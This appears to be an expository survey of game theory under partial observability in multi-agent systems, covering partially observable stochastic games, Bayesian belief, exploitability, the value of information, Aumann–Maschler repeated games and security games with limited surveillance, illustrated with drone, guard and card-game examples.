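# Partial observability in multi-agent systems: what a partially informed attacker or defender can learn and exploit

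## What can be hidden from an attacker or a defender?

A multi-agent system is a group of decision-makers, such as robots, computer programs or people, that act in a shared environment and affect each other's results. The system is partially observable when at least one of them cannot see everything relevant to its choices. In poker, for example, players cannot see each other's hands. Similarly, a guard may be unable to watch every door, and a burglar may not know where the guard is. Researchers in game theory, robotics, computer security and machine learning study how much an attacker can achieve with a poor view of its target, and how much a defender loses with a poor view of the attacker.

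In this literature, an agent is anything that takes actions and receives rewards, which are numbers that measure how well it is doing. An observation is whatever the agent receives through its sensors, its screen or its hand of cards. A policy, which game theorists call a strategy, is the rule the agent uses to choose actions based on what it has observed so far. The rule can include chance. For example, a goalkeeper who randomly dives left 60% of the time is following a mixed strategy.

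### A drone chase, written as a game

The standard model is the partially observable stochastic game, or POSG, in which several agents act over time, each with its own observations, actions and rewards. Bernstein, Hansen and colleagues (2004), in *Dynamic Programming for Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, define it as a list of seven parts. Suppose that a hunter drone is chasing an intruder drone over a grid of 100 city blocks. (The example is a cut-down version of a game that Hespanha, Prandini and Sastry (2000), in *Probabilistic Pursuit-Evasion Games*, built for a team of pursuers and one evader.) The parts are then:

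- *I*, the set of agents: the hunter and the intruder.
- *S*, the set of states. A state is a full description of the situation at one moment. Two positions on 100 blocks give 10,000 states, and many more if nobody knows which blocks contain obstacles, because the layout then belongs to the state as well.
- *b*₀, the probabilities of the possible starting states. An imperfect map enters the model here.
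- *A*ᵢ, the actions open to agent *i*: the neighbouring blocks it can try to fly to.
- *O*ᵢ, the observations that agent *i* may receive, for instance "radar contact" or "no contact".
- *P*, the probability of each next state and each set of observations, given the current state and everyone's actions. This covers both the physics (a gust may keep a drone where it is) and the sensors (the radar may miss).
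- *R*ᵢ, the reward of agent *i*: say 1 for the hunter on capture, and −1 for the intruder.

At each stage, all agents act at once, and each then receives its reward and its own observation. With a single agent, the model is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the standard model of decision-making when the agent cannot see the whole state.

*O* and *P* determine what each agent sees, and modellers have a lot of freedom in choosing them. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that an agent's observation may or may not include the other agent's last action. *SUB-PLAY* (Ma, Dai and colleagues, 2024), a study of attacks on teams of learning agents, lists three causes of a partial view: noise or obstacles, limited sensor range, and boundaries set by rules or permissions. Rewards can also leak information. If the hunter's score depended on how close the intruder was, the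 hunter could use the score to estimate that distance. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) prevents this by making the learner's reward a function of its own observation.

Models also differ in which side has partial information, so a result about "partial observability" means little unless the reader knows which side that is. Hespanha and colleagues let the evader see everything the pursuers see, as a worst case for the pursuers. Marcotte, Haggenmiller and colleagues go further and give the evader perfect knowledge. Ma and colleagues give the team under attack the full state and the attacker a partial view. Kartik and Nayyar (2019), in *Upper and Lower Values in Zero-sum Stochastic Games with Asymmetric Information*, start from a general model in which possibly no one knows the state, then work out the case of a fully informed defender and a partly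 informed attacker.

### State, policy and goals

Partial observability means little until we specify what the agent cannot observe. The agent may not know the current state, such as where a drone is or which cards the opponent holds. Or it may not know the opponent's policy, or the opponent's goals, which the model represents as rewards. In *Best-response play in partially observable card games*, Oliehoek, Spaan and Vlassis rightly treat the deal and the opponent's way of playing as separate sources of uncertainty in poker, because an agent can know either one without the other.

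Suppose an attacker has watched a patrol for a year and knows its whole policy, which is to choose a gate at random each night, with a 60% chance of guarding the north gate and a 40% chance of guarding the south. The attacker still doesn't know the realised deployment, meaning where the guards will be tonight, because the guards make a new draw each evening. The reverse happens in chess, where both players see every piece but neither knows what the other will do next. *Constant-Memory Strategies in Stochastic Games* (2025) analyses a similar case, in which the state is completely observable and only the opponents' choice among several strategies is hidden.

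An opponent's goals can be hidden even when its location or policy is known. *UAV/UGV Search and Capture of Goal-oriented Uncertain Targets*, by Sinay, Agmon and colleagues, considers a defending team of aerial and ground robots that knows neither where the attackers are nor where they are heading. A good radar fix would give the team the attackers' positions but not their destinations. Knowing an opponent's goals does not by itself reveal its policy either. Everyone knows the payoffs of rock-paper-scissors, but that does not help predict the next throw. Someone who knew an intruder's complete policy could predict its behaviour as well as anyone could, without knowing its goals. Goals matter to an observer mostly when the policy is unknown or about to change, because the observer then has to infer the opponent's actions from its goals.

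What an agent sees while it learns may also differ from what it sees when it acts. Ma and colleagues describe a common arrangement, centralised training with decentralised execution, in which a central process guides the whole team during training and each member decides for itself afterwards. An attacker might buy the same model of drone that its target flies, practise against it with a full view from cameras in a hangar, and then attack with only the partial view from an onboard radar. Even in the hangar, the attacker may have only black-box access, meaning that it can fly against the drone but cannot read the drone's policy.

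### Belief and Bayes' rule

An agent that cannot see the state can still hold a belief about it: a probability for each possibility, given everything observed so far. Bayes' rule is the recipe for updating that belief. Zhang, Liang and Liu (2026), in *Mobile Target Search with Imperfect Perception*, apply it to searchers whose sensors both miss targets and raise false alarms. Suppose that a sensor fires with probability 0.8 if the intruder is in the block below and with probability 0.2 if it is not, and that the hunter starts out undecided, with a belief of 0.5. The sensor fires. The new belief is the probability of a true alarm divided by the probability of any alarm:

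(0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8

Silence would have lowered the belief to 0.2. If the intruder stays put and the sensor's errors are independent, a second alarm raises the belief from 0.8 to about 0.94, while silence after the first alarm returns it to 0.5. The result also depends heavily on the starting belief. If the hunter initially gives the block only a 1% chance, because the intruder could be over any of 100 blocks, one alarm from the same sensor raises that to about 4%.

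Because the intruder moves, each update must also predict where it will go next. Zhang and colleagues make this prediction using the strategy they expect the intruder to follow. Suppose there are only two blocks and the hunter's belief is 0.8 for the left one. If the intruder switches blocks a quarter of the time, the belief for the left block should drop to 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.65 before the next reading. A hunter that wrongly assumes the intruder is hovering in place will stay at 0.8, so not knowing the intruder's policy leaves it with a wrong belief about the position, even though the sensor worked as specified.

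Oliehoek, Witwicki and Kaelbling (2019), in *A Sufficient Statistic for Influence in Structured Multiagent Environments*, state the standard result that a single agent's belief is a sufficient statistic. If its model is correct, an agent that acts on its belief can do as well as one that remembers every action and observation. The latest observation alone is generally not enough. The problem is harder with several agents because each has its own belief and must also account for what the others will do. Bernstein and colleagues therefore define an agent's belief over pairs of a state and a plan for the other agents.

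### Best responses, exploitability and commitment

A best response is the policy that does best against a fixed policy of the opponent. In the two-gate example, the attacker scores 1 if it reaches an unguarded gate and 0 if it meets the patrol. The defender loses exactly what the attacker gains, so the game is zero-sum. Against the 60/40 patrol, the attacker's best response is to try the south gate every time, for an average score of 0.6.

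The defender could do better than the 60/40 patrol by tossing a fair coin, which holds any attacker to an expected payoff of 0.5. An attacker that tosses a fair coin also gets 0.5 against any patrol. These two policies form a Nash equilibrium, in which each policy is a best response to the other, and 0.5 is the value of the game. A policy's exploitability is how much more than this value a best-responding opponent gets against it. It is 0.1 for the 60/40 patrol and zero for the fair coin. Oliehoek, Spaan and Vlassis checked that an equilibrium policy has zero exploitability in a small poker game with eight cards and two coins per player, where the value is 0.0625 coins a game to the dealer. A gambler who played a computed best response to the dealer's equilibrium policy still lost 0.0625 coins a game.

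Exploitability is measured against the value of a game, so it only makes sense if the game has one. Kartik and Nayyar define an upper value and a lower value. In the gate game, the upper value is the lowest score the defender can be sure of holding the attacker to, and the lower value is the highest score the attacker can be sure of getting. If neither player may randomise, the upper value is 1 and the lower value is 0, so the game has no single value. The two are guaranteed to be equal when each player may randomise and remembers its own past observations and actions. For games too large to solve exactly, *HSVI can solve zero-sum Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (2022) uses what opponents could earn with best responses to bound the distance from the value.

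(One trap: opposed interests do not guarantee a zero-sum game at every step. The pursuers of Hespanha and colleagues maximise the probability of capture at the next moment and the evader minimises it, but each side computes that probability from its own observations. The two numbers differ, so each single step is a game with a nonzero sum.)

In a Stackelberg game one side, the leader, commits to a policy, and the other side, the follower, learns the policy and responds to it. This order suits security, where a defender often has to set up a routine that an attacker can study. *Secure Control under Partial Observability with Temporal Logic Constraints* (Ramasubramanian, Clark and colleagues, 2019) uses much the same order. The defender commits to a policy, and the adversary observes it, gets its own imperfect view of the state, and responds. The defender looks for the policy with the best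 result against the worst response. If the policy is random, the follower learns the probabilities but not which action will be chosen. In the gate game, the attacker still gets 0.5 if the defender announces "we toss a fair coin each night", but gets 1 if the defender announces the result of tonight's toss.

### Why a fixed opponent makes the problem one-sided

Solving a POSG outright is very hard, largely because there are so many possible plans. A plan has to name an action for every sequence of observations. With only two actions and two observations, an agent has 2 plans for one step, 8 for two, 128 for three and 32,768 for four. Bernstein and colleagues worked on a problem of that size, in which two radio nodes share a channel. A program that kept every plan ran out of memory after the third step. Their method reached the fourth by discarding plans that could never be worth following,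 and kept only about 1%.

An attacker faces a simpler problem if its victim's policy does not change. Suppose a hunter is attacking an intruder that turns left with probability 0.7 in some situation. For the hunter, this is equivalent to a 0.7 chance that the wind pushes the intruder left. The hunter can weight the consequences of each action the intruder might take by that action's probability and add them up, which gives the probability of each next state given the hunter's own action. The intruder can then be treated as part of the environment, and the game becomes a POMDP in which the hunter is the only decision-maker.

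An intruder acts on what it has observed, most of which the hunter can't see. If the intruder turns left whenever it hears a motor, the hunter needs to know whether it heard one. Oliehoek, Witwicki and Kaelbling handle this by adding the other agents' full histories of actions and observations to the hidden state, so that the hunter's belief covers where the intruder is and what it has done and observed. This reduction is exact, but often far too big to use. They compare it to carrying a table with someone while reasoning about the inner workings of that person's brain. In small card games, only a limited number of beliefs can arise, so Oliehoek, Spaan and Vlassis could solve theirs exactly. Their best response did not need to randomise, because randomising protects against an opponent who adapts and theirs was fixed.

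The attacker does not need to know the fixed policy for certain. *Constant-Memory Strategies in Stochastic Games* proves that if the opponents follow one of several limited-memory strategies, and the agent knows how likely each is, finding the best response is again a POMDP, with the opponents' strategy as the hidden part of the state. If the attacker controls a team, the attackers must still coordinate after the victim's policy is fixed, even though each sees something different. Ma and colleagues study teams of attackers, so fixing the victim's policy leaves them with a smaller POSG.

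All of this assumes that the victim's policy stays fixed. Ma and colleagues defend the assumption for physical machines. They argue that a manufacturer freezes the policy of the robots it sells because a robot that experiments may break, and that months or years can pass between updates. If the victim keeps learning, the probabilities that the attacker worked out become outdated.

### The information gap

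The information gap is how much more an agent could achieve with full information than with the information it has. In the gate game, the attacker below knows the patrol's probabilities. With full information, it would also see tonight's deployment.

| Patrol's policy (north/south) | Attacker's score, knowing the policy | Score, seeing tonight's deployment | Information gap | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
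| 50/50 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 60/40 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 100/0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

The gap is widest against the patrol that is impossible to exploit. It disappears against the patrol that never varies, because an attacker who knows that policy has nothing left to learn. A small gap therefore does not mean that the defender is safe here.

In larger games, researchers can't calculate the value of extra information by hand, so they train agents with and without it and compare their scores. A fair comparison keeps the opponent and the training the same and changes only the observations. If the opponent can adapt to the better-informed agent, the difference in scores reflects both the value of the information and the effect of the adaptation. Against a fixed opponent, an agent that finds its best response can't do worse by seeing more, because it can ignore the extra information. In practice,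 agents find only approximate best responses, and an agent with more to observe may need longer to learn. If it scores lower, that is evidence about the training method, and the information may still have been worth having.

The experimenter must also say what "full" means, since an agent that sees every position may still know nothing about the opponent's policy. The change in observations should apply in both training and deployment. An agent that trained with a full view and then lost half of it will do badly partly because it lacks information and partly because it never trained with a partial view.

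## Is a player that sees less always worse off?

Extra information can't hurt an agent that faces a fixed opponent, because the agent can ignore it. If the opponent can respond, the effect depends on the game. In a zero-sum game, extra information still never lowers the score a player can guarantee itself. In other games it can hurt, and a player sometimes does better if everyone knows it hasn't seen the information. Even in a zero-sum game, acting on private information reveals it to the opponent, so a well-informed player that faces the same opponent repeatedly may have to act for a long time as if it knew nothing.

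### One decision-maker

Suppose a hunter drone has to guess which of two equally likely blocks an intruder is in. Its sensor points to the right block 80% of the time, so by following the sensor, the hunter is right 80% of the time. If the reading reaches the hunter over a bad radio link that flips one reading in ten, the hunter's success rate drops to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74.

The signal from the bad link is a garbling of the clean one, meaning that anyone with the clean signal can produce the bad one by adding noise, without looking at the intruder again. The clean signal is therefore never worse, because a hunter that has it can flip one reading in ten at random, copy whatever a hunter with the bad link would do, and get the same average score in any task. The statistician David Blackwell also proved the harder converse, that if one signal is at least as good as another in every decision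 problem, the other is a garbling of it. Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel (2020), in *Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games and a Partial Converse*, state his theorem for finitely many states and signals and extend part of it to continuous ones.

For many pairs of signals, neither is a garbling of the other. Suppose that the intruder is in the block below with probability 0.5 and that the hunter has one net to drop. Sensor A fires half the time if the intruder is there and never if it isn't. Sensor B always fires if the intruder is there, and half the time if it isn't. The hunter's best average score depends on what a hit and a wasted net are worth:

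| Score for a hit / a wasted net | No sensor | Sensor A | Sensor B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / −3 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 3 / −1 | 1 | 1 | 1.25 |

Sensor A is always right when it gives an alarm, and sensor B is always right when it doesn't. The hunter needs A if wasting a net is the worse mistake and B if missing a chance is, so neither sensor can be said to see less than the other. An experiment that compares a partial view with a full one avoids this problem if the partial view is a garbling of the full one, as when the experimenter masks some of an attacker's inputs.

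### Zero-sum games

In a zero-sum game, a player's value is the highest average score that it can guarantee against any opponent. If the player gets an extra signal, all its old policies are still available, because a policy may ignore the signal. The opponent gets no new signal, so its policies are unchanged. Each old policy therefore guarantees the same score as before, and the player's value can't fall. This holds even if the opponent finds out about the signal and changes its behaviour, since a guarantee already covers everything the opponent could do.

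The same argument applies to the opponent, whose extra information can only lower the player's value. *Value-based distance between the information structures* (2019) states that a player gains when its own information improves or its opponent's gets worse. The economist Marcin Pęski found the exact condition under which a change in information is sure not to hurt a player in any zero-sum game, and Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel extend it to continuous signals and actions. For an attacker and a defender whose sensors err independently, a change of sensors meets this condition for the attacker only if the attacker's old signal is a garbling of its new one and the defender's new signal is a garbling of its old one. If both sides get better sensors, the theory alone doesn't determine who gains.

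Bassan, Gossner and Zamir (1997), in *'I Don't Want to Know !'*, point out that zero-sum games guarantee that extra information won't hurt a player only if the players share the same initial beliefs. If a burglar and a guard start with different probabilities for the same hidden fact, the expected payoffs they calculate no longer add up to zero. The guarantee also holds only on average. A hunter whose sensor is right 80% of the time will still go to the wrong block on some nights.

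### When it costs money to know

Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel retell a card game from *Positive value of information in games* (Bassan, Gossner and colleagues, 2003). A dealer draws a card that is equally likely to be red or black. Ann guesses the colour aloud, and then Ben guesses. If they guess the same colour, each gets $2. If they disagree, whoever is right gets $6 and the other gets nothing.

If neither has seen the card, Ben always contradicts Ann, because an even chance of $6 beats a certain $2. Each earns $3 on average. Now let Ann see the card first, and let Ben know that she has. Ann does best to guess the true colour, so Ben copies her and both get $2. (Lying doesn't help her. If Ben copies the lie she still gets $2, and if he contradicts it she gets nothing.) Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel give the payoffs for the cases in which neither player or both players know the colour, and the other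 two cases follow from the same rules:

| Who has seen the card | Ann's average | Ben's average |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $3 | $3 |
| Ann only | $2 | $2 |
| Ben only | $1 | $4 |
| Both | $2 | $2 |

Ann loses $1 by seeing the card if Ben hasn't seen it, but gains $1 if he has. Together they receive $6 when they disagree and only $4 when they agree, and they always agree once Ann knows the colour.

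If Ann peeked at the card in secret, Ben would keep contradicting her and she would earn $6 every time. Seeing the card therefore gains her $3 if Ben doesn't know she has seen it, but loses her $1 if he does. As long as Ben's policy stays fixed, Ann is a lone decision-maker, so Blackwell's argument applies and the extra information can't hurt her. She loses money when Ben knows she has seen the card because he changes his policy in response.

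Seeing an opponent's move can hurt a player in the same way. Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues (2014), in *Value of information in noncooperative games*, use the example of two competing manufacturers. Suppose, for illustration, that production is free and the price is 120 minus the firms' total output. If the firms choose at the same time, each makes 40 units and earns 1,600. If one firm sees the other's output before choosing, the leader makes 60 units and earns 1,800, while the follower's best reply is to make 30 and earn 900. The follower would do better if it could convince the leader that it will make 40 units whatever it sees. But once the leader has made 60, making 40 would earn the follower only 800, so the leader has no reason to believe it. In a zero-sum game, a player can ignore what it sees and still guarantee itself the same payoff as before, whether or not its opponent believes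 it will do so. Bertschinger and colleagues prove that almost every game allows some small change that gives a player more information but a lower payoff, unless the modeller restricts which features of the game can change.

Einy, Moreno and Shitovitz (2003) cite the economist Jack Hirshleifer's 1971 result that better public information can make everyone who shares a risk worse off on average, as judged before the information arrives. Suppose one of two farmers will lose his whole harvest and the other will bring in 100 sacks. Neither knows which he will be, so they agree to split the sacks and each is sure of 50. If a reliable forecast is due before they sign, the lucky farmer will refuse to share, so before the forecast each faces an even chance of 100 sacks or none. The average is still 50, but anyone who dislikes risk would prefer no forecast.

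An outsider may be able to make money from these effects. Kamien, Tauman and Zamir (1990), in *On the value of information in a strategic conflict*, analyse a "maven", who knows something relevant to a game without playing in it. They define the inducible set as the outcomes the maven can make the game's only Nash equilibrium by passing on information, and use it to calculate what the maven's knowledge is worth. In the card game, an onlooker who has seen the card could offer to tell Ben for a price, and threaten to tell Ann if he refuses. Ben earns $4 if he is told and $2 if Ann is, so he should be willing to pay up to $2, even though seeing the card earns him only $1 more than he would get if nobody knew it.

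A player can also know more about the state than its rival and still earn less. Awaya and Krishna (2020), in *On Fundamental versus Strategic Uncertainty*, find this in the unique equilibrium of some global games, in which each player receives its own noisy signal of the payoffs before choosing. Their explanation is that the better-informed player may be less sure of what its rival will do, even if it has no doubt about the payoffs.

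Bassan, Gossner and colleagues find that more information benefits every player in a general-sum game if a single outcome is best for all of them. Teammates with a common score have such an outcome. Attackers and defenders usually don't, and their conflicts are often not zero-sum either. For example, a burglar and a guard may both want to avoid a gunfight, and in some patrols the defender does better when the attacker observes more.

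### Acting on a secret gives it away

Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler worked out how much a player should use its information if every use reveals some of it. Their results appeared from 1966 in technical reports for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, according to *Using or Hiding Private Information?* (Jacquemet and Koessler, 2011). In their model, chance picks one of two states, *a* or *b*, once, at the start. One player learns which, and the other knows only *p*, the probability of state *a*. They then play the same zero-sum game repeatedly. Both see each other's actions after every round, but the uninformed player doesn't see the score.

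Renault (2008), in *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information*, gives three small examples, to which stories can be added. In one, a burglar knows which of two warehouses holds valuable goods, and the owner restocks it every morning. Each night the burglar visits one warehouse and a guard watches one. The burglar scores 1 if he reaches the goods unguarded:

| | Goods north, guard south | Goods north, guard north | Goods south, guard south | Goods south, guard north |
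|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burglar goes north | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Burglar goes south | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose *p* = 1/2. On a single night, the burglar should go straight to the goods, for an average score of 1/2. If he does this every night, then after the first visit the guard knows where the goods are, and the burglar gets nothing from then on.

His alternative is to act as if he didn't know. The two then play the average of the two games, weighted by *p*, and *u*(*p*) is the value of that average game. If the burglar goes north with probability *x*, he averages *px* when the guard is in the south and (1 − *p*)(1 − *x*) when the guard is in the north. The guard will choose whichever is lower, so the burglar makes them equal by setting *x* = 1 − *p*, which gives *u*(*p*) = *p*(1 − *p*). At *p* = 1/2, he visits the empty warehouse half the time and averages 1/4, the best he can do over many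 nights. If the guard also knew where the goods were, the burglar would get 0.

Renault's second game reverses the signs (and swaps the two states). Each day, a courier takes either the north or the south road. An ambush is possible on only one of them, and the courier knows which. A robber waits at one road, and the courier loses 1 if he takes the dangerous road when the robber is there. If the courier ignored what he knows, he would average *u*(*p*) = −*p*(1 − *p*), which is −1/4 at *p* = 1/2. He should instead take the safe road every day. He then loses nothing, because the robber learns which road is dangerous but can't use that knowledge against him.

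The third game has no such simple story:

| | State *a*: Left | Middle | Right | State *b*: Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| Bottom | 4 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 4 | 2 |

If the informed player fully reveals the state, the opponent can hold the informed player's payoff to 0 by playing Middle in state *a* and Left in state *b*. If the informed player reveals nothing, the opponent believes each state has probability 1/2 and can still hold that payoff to 0 by playing Right.

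The informed player can do better by revealing a little of what it knows. Before the first round, it picks a row and then plays that row in every round. It picks Top with probability 3/4 in state *a* and 1/4 in state *b*. If the opponent sees Top, its belief in state *a* rises from 1/2 to 3/4 by Bayes' rule. At that belief, the opponent loses 3 on average by playing Left and 1 by playing Middle or Right, so the informed player gets at least 1 a round. If the opponent sees Bottom, its belief drops to 1/4 and the same holds with Left and Middle exchanged.

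Aumann and Maschler proved that the value of the long repeated game is exactly cav *u*(*p*), the concavification of *u*, which is the smallest concave function that is nowhere below *u*. Its graph has the shape of a string stretched tightly over the top of the graph of *u* against *p*. In the warehouse game, the graph of *u* is a dome, so the string lies on it and the burglar should hide what he knows. In the road game, the graph is a bowl, and the string runs straight across the top from *p* = 0 to *p* = 1. In the third game, the graph is shaped like an M with peaks at 1/4 and 3/4, and the string runs straight from one peak to the other, above the dip.

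The informed player can always reach the string because of what Renault calls the splitting lemma. It can give its opponent any set of beliefs, with any probabilities, as long as the beliefs weighted by those probabilities average to *p*. To make the opponent believe with overall probability *λ* that state *a* has probability *q*, it sends the matching signal in state *a* with probability *λq*/*p*. In the third game, this probability is (1/2 × 3/4) / (1/2) = 3/4.

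At *p* = 1/2, the long-run scores of the informed player are:

| Game | If neither knew the state | If it alone knows | If both knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouses | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Roads | −1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| Third game | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The uninformed player's information gap is the difference between the last two columns, which is 1/4, 0 and 1 in the three rows. The informed player's gain from its own knowledge is a different quantity, equal to 0, 1/4 and 1. In the warehouse game, the burglar gains nothing in the long run from knowing where the goods are, but he gains 1/4 a night from the guard's ignorance.

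### Why the informed player can't get more

The proof that cav *u* is also an upper limit rests on how far a belief can move. Write *pₜ* for the guard's belief in state *a* after night *t*. If he updates by Bayes' rule, his belief today is the average of the beliefs he might hold tomorrow. For any quantity with this property, the expected squared change between two nights equals the increase in the expected square:

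E(*pₜ*₊₁ − *pₜ*)² = E(*pₜ*₊₁²) − E(*pₜ*²)

Adding these up over *n* nights cancels everything except the first and last terms, which leaves E(*pₙ*²) − *p*². Since a probability is at most 1, its square is never larger than itself, so the total is at most *p* − *p*² = *p*(1 − *p*). At *p* = 1/2, the squared changes in the guard's belief add up to at most 1/4 on average, however long he watches. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average size of a nightly change is then at most √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For *p* = 1/2, this is 0.05 over 100 nights and 0.005 over 10,000.

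The next step ties the burglar's profit to these changes. Renault measures how much the informed player uses its information by how far its action probabilities in the true state differ from their average over the states that the opponent still considers possible. He proves that the expected size of this difference is equal to the expected movement of the opponent's belief. A burglar can't use his knowledge in any round without moving the guard's belief by the same amount. If the guard plays optimally for his current belief, the burglar therefore scores at most *u*(*pₜ*) plus the largest possible payoff, *M*, times the movement. His beliefs average to *p*, so the average of *u*(*pₜ*) can't exceed cav *u*(*p*). The value *vₙ* of the game with *n* rounds then satisfies

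cav *u*(*p*) ≤ *vₙ*(*p*) ≤ cav *u*(*p*) + *M* × (sum over states *k* of √(*pₖ*(1 − *pₖ*))) / √*n*

For two equally likely states, the sum is 1, so the error term is *M*/√*n*. In the warehouse game, the burglar's average is between 0.25 and 0.35 over 100 nights, and between 0.25 and 0.26 over 10,000.

To follow his belief exactly, the guard would have to know the burglar's policy. That assumption is fine in the proof, which only requires a best reply to each policy in turn, but a real guard can't make it. Renault describes a method, due to Elon Kohlberg, that works without it. The guard keeps a running average of what the burglar would have scored so far if the goods were in the north, and another for the south. He tries to keep both at or below 1/4. If only the northern average is too high, he guards the north. If both are too high, he guards each warehouse with a probability proportional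 to its average's excess over 1/4. Whatever the burglar does, his average score over *n* nights will then exceed 1/4 by at most 2/√*n*, even though the guard never finds out where the goods are.

### Short games with human players

In a game of only a few rounds, the informed player can get well above cav *u*. The simplest plan in the warehouse game is to hide the information until the final night and use it then, when secrecy no longer matters. Jacquemet and Koessler calculated the exact values for a version with payoffs ten times as large, in which this plan is optimal for up to three rounds. With four or five rounds, the informed player should reveal a very small amount of information before the final night, but this improves the payoff very little.

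They also had people play the game for money at the University of Strasbourg in 2007. In 33 pairs, one player knew the state. In a control group, neither player knew it, and the theoretical score for that version is 2.5 at every length.

| Rounds | Informed, theory | Informed, measured | Uninformed, measured | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00 | 4.62 | 2.19 | 2.43 |
| 2 | 3.75 | 3.14 | 2.50 | 0.64 |
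| 3 | 3.33 | 3.53 | 2.85 | 0.68 |
| 4 | 3.21 | 3.09 | 2.47 | 0.62 |
| 5 | 3.07 | 2.65 | 2.10 | 0.55 |

The informed players revealed more than they should have, as did participants in an earlier experiment by Nick Feltovich. Having the information still helped them at every game length, though the evidence is weak for games of two to five rounds, with p-values between about 0.04 and 0.09. Jacquemet and Koessler also tested a game in which the informed player should reveal everything, and the average payoff was within 0.3 points of the theoretical value at every length. The uninformed players in that game inferred too little from their opponents' moves. If opponents are generally slow to draw conclusions, using private information carelessly will hurt a player less than the theory predicts.

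### What the theorem takes for granted

The theorem assumes that both players know the payoffs in each state and the probability *p*, that each sees the other's actions, that the state never changes, and that the uninformed player plays well. The last assumption matters a great deal to an attacker: the burglar can guarantee 1/4 a night against the best possible guard, but he could average 1/2 by going straight to the goods if the guard tossed a coin every night and never learned.

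He could also average 1/2 against an excellent guard who can't see where he has been. *Approachability of Convex Sets in Games with Partial Monitoring* (2011) covers games in which the uninformed player gets only a signal about the actions. The cav *u* formula still holds if *u* is redefined so that the informed player may use its knowledge in any way that doesn't affect the opponent's signals. A burglar who leaves no trace can therefore use his knowledge freely, and a guard who knows neither where the goods are nor where the burglar has been loses 1/2 a night. Seeing the burglar's past visits reduces that loss to 1/4, and knowing where the goods are reduces it to 0.

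How long the uninformed player stays in the game can matter. Waizmann (2022), in *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information and Short-Run Players*, replaces the single opponent with a series of short-lived ones, as if the owner hired a new guard every night. If each newcomer sees all past actions, the limit is still cav *u*. If they see past actions imperfectly, the informed player can sometimes earn strictly more than it would against one long-lived opponent. The scoring rule matters less. *The Maxmin Value of Repeated Games with Incomplete Information on One Side* (2025) proves that cav *u* is still the most the informed player can guarantee for a wide class of payoffs that depend only on the long run, including some that are not averages.

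A secret with many possible values takes longer to leak. With *K* equally likely states, the sum in the error term is √(*K* − 1), which is about 100 for a four-digit code with 10,000 possible values. After 10,000 rounds the error term is still as large as *M*, so the bound places no useful limit on the informed player. The error term falls to a tenth of *M* only after a million rounds. With infinitely many states, the long-run result itself can fail, which *Repeated games of incomplete information with large sets of states* (2012) attributes to the opponent's "infinite lack of knowledge".

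If each player has a secret of its own, the infinitely repeated game may not have a value. Renault gives an example, found by Jean-François Mertens and Shmuel Zamir, in which one player can guarantee itself no more than −1/4 and the other can't be sure of holding it below 0. Each would like to see what the other reveals before revealing anything itself. The values of the finite games still converge as the games get longer.

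A state that changes over time is less of an obstacle. *The value of Markov Chain Games with incomplete information on both sides* (2012) reports that Renault proved a very similar theorem for a secret that changes at random from round to round, with only one player informed. Kartik and Nayyar go further and let both players influence the state. Their defender is fully informed and also knows what the attacker has observed. They prove that this game has a value, and that the defender can play optimally by basing each action on its private information and on the belief implied by the information both sides share. To use its private information safely, the defender has to keep track of what the attacker could have worked out so far.

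## How much can an attacker learn by watching a defender?

An attacker that watches a patrol for many days can estimate its policy, or how often the guards are in each place. If the attacker instead glimpses the defences just before it strikes, it learns something about the realised deployment, or where the guards are now. In a zero-sum game, an attacker gains little from long surveillance of a defender that randomises well, but it can gain a lot from a glimpse of a single guard post.

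Take the two-gate patrol that guards the south gate on only 40% of nights, against which an attacker that knows the policy scores 0.6. An attacker that doesn't know it can watch for an odd number of nights and then try the gate where it saw the guards less often:

| Nights watched | Chance of choosing the south gate | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (coin toss) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
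| 5 | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| 21 | 0.83 | 0.57 |
| 101 | 0.98 | 0.60 |

Watching can add at most 0.1, the patrol's exploitability, and it adds nothing against guards that toss a fair coin.

### A model of surveillance

Researchers study larger versions of this problem as security games, in which a defender spreads a few guards over many targets and an attacker picks one target. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2011) describes two programs built on such games: ARMOR, which schedules checkpoints and dog patrols at Los Angeles International Airport, and IRIS, which assigns US air marshals to flights. Both programs assume that the attacker knows the defender's mixed strategy exactly. *Security Games with Limited Surveillance* (An, Kempe and colleagues, 2012) drops that assumption. In its example, an attacker drives past the airport's entrances on 20 days, notes where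 the checkpoints are, and strikes a week later.

Their attacker starts with a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way of spreading probability over all the mixed strategies that the defender might be using. The distribution has one parameter, *α*, for each possible deployment. Suppose that there are *N* possible deployments and that the attacker has seen deployment *A* on *o* of the *τ* days it watched. By Bayes' rule, it then expects to meet deployment *A* with probability

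(*α*(*A*) + *o* + 1) / (sum of all the *α*s + *N* + *τ*)

The attacker starts as if it had already seen each deployment *α* + 1 times. It estimates the chance that a target is guarded by adding up the probabilities of all the deployments that cover that target. It then attacks the target with the highest expected payoff. The defender knows the attacker's initial belief and how many days it will watch, but not which days, so it can't change its behavior on just those days to mislead the attacker.

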